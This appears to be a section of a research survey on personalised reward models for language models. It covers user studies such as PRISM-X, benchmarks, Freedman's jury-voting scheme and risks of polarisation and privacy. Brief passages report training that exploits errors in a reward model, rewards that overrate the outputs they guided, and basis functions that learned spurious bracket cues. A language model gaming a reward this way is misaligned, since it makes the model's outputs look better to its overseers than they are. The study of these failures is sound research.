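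*Personalized RewardBench* appears to be an exception, since VPL and GPO beat the pooled model there by 6 to 10 points in two of three subject areas. But a language model wrote one response to meet each user's stated needs and another to avoid them, so the choices are not the users' own. The benchmark's standard test also withholds the user's history from the models, so an advantage on that test can't come from knowing the user's tastes.

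### PRISM participants two years later

The most direct evidence from people comes from an experiment on generated text. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back about two years after the original study. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model. The second was trained further on all PRISM participants' choices, and the third was trained similarly but with a personal component. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

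The personal component resembles reward factorisation. It is trained with P-DPO, which represents each participant as a weighted sum of shared vectors and places the result in front of the prompt as ten artificial words. Training adjusts the shared vectors, the personal weights and the language model together, so no frozen embedding restricts what the model can learn. The training data included the participants' own earlier choices, which should favour personal weights.

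| Version | Chosen as best first response | Rating after the conversation, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified model | 22.0% | |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants rated conversations from 0 to 100. Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the improvement that personal training did. When participants chose one of these two versions as the best first response, they picked the personal one about 53% of the time. The evidence for a difference is mixed. After correction for multiple tests, the 1.5-point difference in ratings was significant (p = 0.035), but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). When participants ranked the versions after the full conversation, neither came first significantly more often than the other.

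Changing tastes are probably not the main reason the gain is so small, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of what they wanted from an AI still applied. Inconsistent judgments may have hidden part of the gain. Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with the ranking the same person gave in the same session, and the two agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time.

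The experiment also shows that measuring such small gains with simulated users is risky. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations. GPT-4o reproduced the broad order but put pooled training ahead of personal training. The tests that used language models to judge responses chosen by PReF and VRF could contain similar errors.

A small benefit from personal training on PRISM is compatible with RBD's result, because the two experiments measure different things and RBD's could have missed a gain of a few tenths of a point. But the benefit may not have come from knowing the individual, since the personal version also had a different training objective and more parameters than the pooled one. Giving some participants another person's weights, with the rest of the model unchanged, would help separate these explanations.

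## Using the fitted rewards: choosing responses for one user and for a group

Predicting someone's choices better is useful only if it leads to a better response. For a single user, a system can return the candidate with the highest personal reward. For a group sharing one response, it can use several people's fitted rewards as votes. Both uses assume that the rewards differ meaningfully between people. But when one team used PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe to pick responses, giving users somebody else's weights made almost no difference.

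### Picking one of 64 explanations

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used XRec, a task that involves explaining why a product or place suits a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. A 7-billion-parameter language model read a summary of the user and wrote 64 candidate explanations, and each method picked one. ROUGE-L measures how closely the sequence of words in the pick matches the user's own explanation.

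XRec contains no comparisons, so Ma and colleagues constructed them from up to eight of each user's earlier interactions. They treated the candidate with the higher ROUGE-L score in each pair as the user's choice. The personalised methods used these pairs to adapt to each user. Their own ranker is a small network that takes embeddings of the task, the user's summary and the candidate as input, and it needs no comparisons from the user.

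| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Ma and colleagues' ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

SynthesizeMe did little better than a random pick, and the other methods beat random by at least 0.05 on Amazon. When Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's weights or comparisons, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008, which is less than 2% of that gain. Giving their own ranker another user's summary made just as little difference. The ranker is in effect a pooled model, and it beat PReF and LoRe on all three datasets.

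Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the candidates were generated. The language model already had the user's summary when it wrote the 64 explanations, so all of them were written for that user. The only remaining task is to judge which candidate is closest to what the user would have written, and the same criteria may work for every user.

This is plausible, but the way they made the labels could produce the same result. If users' own explanations share a typical length and tone, a method fitted to any user's pairs mostly learns to recognise that format, and the fitted weights would be interchangeable even for candidates written without a summary. Swapping the weights again on candidates generated without the summaries would distinguish the two explanations. The effect of a personal reward also depends on how much the candidates differ. In the best-of-N tests of PReF and VRF, researchers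 deliberately varied the candidates' styles, which gives a personal reward more influence over which response is chosen.

Ma and colleagues argue that much better picks are available. Across nine datasets, they compared four general reward models with an oracle that picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L. The best of the four never achieved more than 23% of the oracle's gain over a random candidate. However, the oracle's picks are based on the same text that determines the score, so some of its gain comes from chance overlaps in phrasing that no knowledge of the user could predict.

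### Does accuracy predict the quality of the response?

*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether the reward models that rank existing responses best also lead to the best new ones. It used each of six general, non-personalised reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model. A larger language model then judged whether the picks met the user's stated needs. The study also trained the small model with each reward model and judged the results in the same way.

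The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for training. The researchers call the benchmark a faithful predictor, mainly because the most accurate reward model also produced the best responses. But the least accurate one, at about 54%, produced the second-best responses in both tests. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with there being no relationship. They are still higher than the 0.09 and 0.14 for an earlier benchmark based on PRISM.

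Training on a reward can also make responses worse. Two of the six trained models met users' needs less often than the original model did. The researchers used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing stopped training from exploiting errors in the reward.

Rezk and colleagues ran a similar test with personalised rewards. They used reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each possible next word. In their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, the model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the score is the overlap in words with the title the researcher chose. The table shows results for 126 new users and a language model with 7 billion parameters.

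| Method | Held-out pairwise accuracy | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | | 45.5 |
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| User's past examples in the prompt | | 48.9 |

The pooled model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, yet the titles were equally good. Part of the reason may be that the rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper, so accuracy partly measures whether a model can match titles to abstracts. A language model already does this well when it writes a title.

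Putting relevant examples of the user's earlier choices in the prompt worked better than any reward. This fits Ma and colleagues' view that most personalisation can happen before a response is selected. But when PRISM participants returned two years later, they liked the chatbot less if its prompt included a written description of them. Examples of a user's writing may be more useful than a description of the user.

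Rezk and colleagues also found a good result for LoRe on TL;DR, where the combined score used in decoding ranked 81% of existing pairs correctly with LoRe's reward and about 60% with the pooled one. But the labels there seem to reflect artificial preferences for long or short summaries. Their results on PRISM were less favourable to all personalised methods. According to an appendix, the accuracies there looked so high because they came from one test comparison per user. On all the test comparisons, the pooled model scored 64.5% rather than 77.9%, and PReF scored 62.7%, in line with what other groups found.

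### A jury of personal rewards

A content rule for an online community or advice on a public question may need one response for everybody. Freedman proposes a way to use factorised rewards for such decisions in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026). The method has three stages:

1. Developers learn basis functions and personal weights from many people's comparisons, as in LoRe but with negative weights allowed.
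2. A language model writes several candidate responses. The system draws a jury from the people with fitted weights, ranks the candidates by each juror's reward, and combines the rankings with a voting rule.
3. As values change, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. Developers keep the basis functions fixed, fit weights for the new people and add them to the pool of jurors.

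The third stage is meant to prevent value lock-in, in which an AI system keeps applying the values of the time it was trained. This stage only requires fitting new weights, so developers could update the jury often.

Maya, Tom and a third juror, Lena, vote between two responses, A and B. As in the introduction, A scores two points higher than B on concision and one point lower on warmth.

| Juror | Weights (concision, warmth) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Vote |
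|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | A |
| Tom | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | B |
| Lena | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | B |

B wins by two votes to one. If the system averaged the three rewards instead, A would win by 0.3, because Maya's preference is much stronger than the other two. A vote ignores how strong each preference is. This stops one person with extreme weights from deciding the outcome, but it also counts Lena's slight preference as much as Maya's clear one. Small errors in the fitted weights can also change the result of a vote. If Lena's fitted weights were (0.35, 0.65), her reward would favour A by 0.05 and A would win.

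The common voting rules all give the majority's choice when there are two candidates, but they can choose different winners when there are more. Plurality counts only first choices, while instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. The Borda count awards points for every position in a ranking, and Copeland's method counts wins in head-to-head contests. Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change which response wins. That matters because language models often produce several similar responses, which could otherwise split their supporters' votes.

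### Jurors from three centuries

Freedman tested the voting and updating stages on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis functions were six moral concerns taken from a psychological questionnaire rather than learned: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand, so that most 16th-century jurors value authority and purity and oppose equality, while most 21st-century jurors do the reverse. The weights fitted to the jurors' comparisons ranked 86% to 91% of new response pairs in the same order as the true weights.

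Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions. The table shows which response, by number, won most often over 200 random juries. It lists two numbers where the winner depended on the voting rule.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

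The mixed juries had ten jurors from each century. On gender equality and marriage, they chose the 16th-century winner under plurality and instant runoff, and the 20th-century winner under the other two rules. A 21st-century winner never won a mixed vote, so adding new jurors is not enough to keep a system up to date if the old ones stay.

Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. The results support this only weakly. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost uncorrelated, yet all four rules produced the same winner on every question. The 21st-century jurors agreed much more, but the rules produced different winners on two of the three questions. With only three questions, it's hard to say what makes the rule matter.

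To keep old jurors from dominating, Freedman proposes using only those recruited in the last ω periods. The distance between the jury's distribution of values and the current population's is then at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)·δ/2

where δ is the most that the population can change in one period. If δ is 0.02, a window of five periods adds at most 0.04. A longer window provides more jurors and so reduces the sampling error, but their values are more out of date.

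The bound compares people only by their weights on the original basis functions. It therefore doesn't account for what may be the most important kind of change, in which people start to disagree about something those functions don't measure, such as the treatment of animals. New weights can't represent that disagreement. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem either, because it uses the same six concerns to describe all three centuries.

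Developers also have to decide whose preferences to learn accurately, and this choice affects the result before anyone votes. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a language model guesses most people's choices and the budget covers human answers to only some of the comparisons. Its method buys the answers that most improve a measure of social welfare. In one setting, an equal improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for a person whose choices the model represents with a score of 0.6 as for someone with a score of 0.8. Buying 20% of the answers gave 75% to 86% of the improvement from buying all of them. However, the people were synthetic personas, so the "human" answers were simulated.

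### When the jurors barely differ

Freedman's simulated jurors have very different values by design. But Eldagla and colleagues found that on PRISM and Community Alignment, people's own fitted rewards predicted their choices no better than another person's did. A jury of 30 such rewards would choose responses much as a single pooled model would.

A jury vote could also make a divided population look united. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but a strong penalty has kept everyone's fitted weights close to the average. Nearly every juror then votes for A, and the vote barely reflects the 40% who prefer B. A pooled reward would at least give A a probability of 60%. Errors in the weights can instead make people look more divided than they are, because jurors with identical tastes may vote differently if each juror's weights are fitted to a few noisy choices. The size of the majority is therefore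 not good evidence of how much people agree.

Still, a jury needs less accuracy about each person than a personal assistant does. In a large jury, independent errors that favour neither response usually leave the majority unchanged. But errors that push every juror in the same direction don't cancel out, and a penalty that pulls everyone towards the average produces such errors.

Shared errors also weaken one of Freedman's arguments for juries, that flaws in many rewards are harder for a language model to exploit than flaws in one. All the jurors use the same basis functions, so a flaw in them can affect every vote. In LoRe's released code, for example, all the functions learned to detect stray brackets in rejected responses. A jury built from them would have voted almost unanimously against any response with brackets.

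Researchers could test the fitted jury directly by having real participants rank the candidate responses and comparing the participants' winner with the jury's. If a single pooled reward picked the participants' winner as often as the jury did, the personal weights would not improve the choice, although the voting procedure might still be easier to audit.

### Reinforcing views and revealing them

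Accurate personal rewards could also do harm. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) raised an early concern in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that personalised models will repeatedly confirm what users already think and, across many users, make society more polarised. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward trained only on someone's past feedback may amplify their more extreme preferences.

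Reward factorisation could do this through the data it collects. After Maya picks one concise response, the system may overestimate how much she cares about concision and show her only concise responses. The responses she compares next will then hardly differ in warmth, so her choices can't reveal that she also likes it. The same could happen with political or religious views. PReF partly guards against this by selecting pairs for which its predictions are least certain.

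We have little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Kirk and colleagues rely mostly on studies of social media and recommender systems, and the main tests of reward factorisation fit each new user once instead of following people over months. Current weights may also have little to do with opinions. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that annotators differed most over whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Giving someone more lists is unlikely to polarise them, but better basis functions might capture more sensitive differences.

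Cai and colleagues also expect personal rewards to be easier to exploit than shared ones, because they come from less data. Rezk and colleagues' results don't show this. They used each reward model to compare titles generated under its guidance with unguided ones. The pooled model scored the guided title higher 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles were barely better, which shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate responses it helped to produce. The figure was 74% for LoRe and about 50% for VPL. These lower figures don't prove that personal rewards are safer, because those rewards may simply have had less influence on the text.

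Privacy is another concern. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models may sort people into categories without their consent. Even if the weights are unlabelled, anyone who has them and the basis functions can score two texts on opposite sides of a religious or political question and see which one the user's reward favours. The risk grows as the weights become more accurate. If swapping two users' weights changes nothing, the weights reveal little about either person but are also of little use. Cai and colleagues recommend storing as little personal information as possible. Deleting the comparisons after fitting would help, since the texts someone has judged can reveal more than the weights do.

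### Replies and limits

The main reply to these objections is that a shared reward also imposes someone's values. Kirk and colleagues point out that fewer than 100 people typically provided the feedback used to align a model, following guidelines written by a few developers. Personal rewards could serve people this process leaves out and give users more control over a tool they rely on.

The argument from representation is strong when the alternative is one response style for everyone. The argument from control is weaker for fitted weights than for other kinds of personalisation, because a user can read and edit a written instruction but not a dozen weights on unnamed functions. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that people's choices may not match what they would endorse on reflection, especially when a system infers preferences from behaviour.

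Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of rules. The first is law, which excludes content such as incitement to genocide. Developers then set limits on legal but risky content, and users can personalise whatever remains, such as style and reading level. A lower level cannot override a higher one.

Filtering out prohibited responses before ranking the rest by the user's reward is safer than adding a safety score to that reward. If no responses are left, the system refuses. With an added score, a prohibited response can still rank first. Suppose it has a personal reward of 6, an acceptable response has 2, and the safety penalty is 3. The prohibited response then scores 3, which is still higher than 2. A larger penalty would fix this case, but the personal reward could exceed it again for a user with larger weights. Cai and colleagues suggest a shared safety model that could act as the filter.

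A jury needs the same filter, since a majority can vote for a response that harms a minority. The filter has to be applied before the vote, and someone other than the jury has to set its limits. Under Kirk and colleagues' proposal, those limits would vary between companies. One company might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions.
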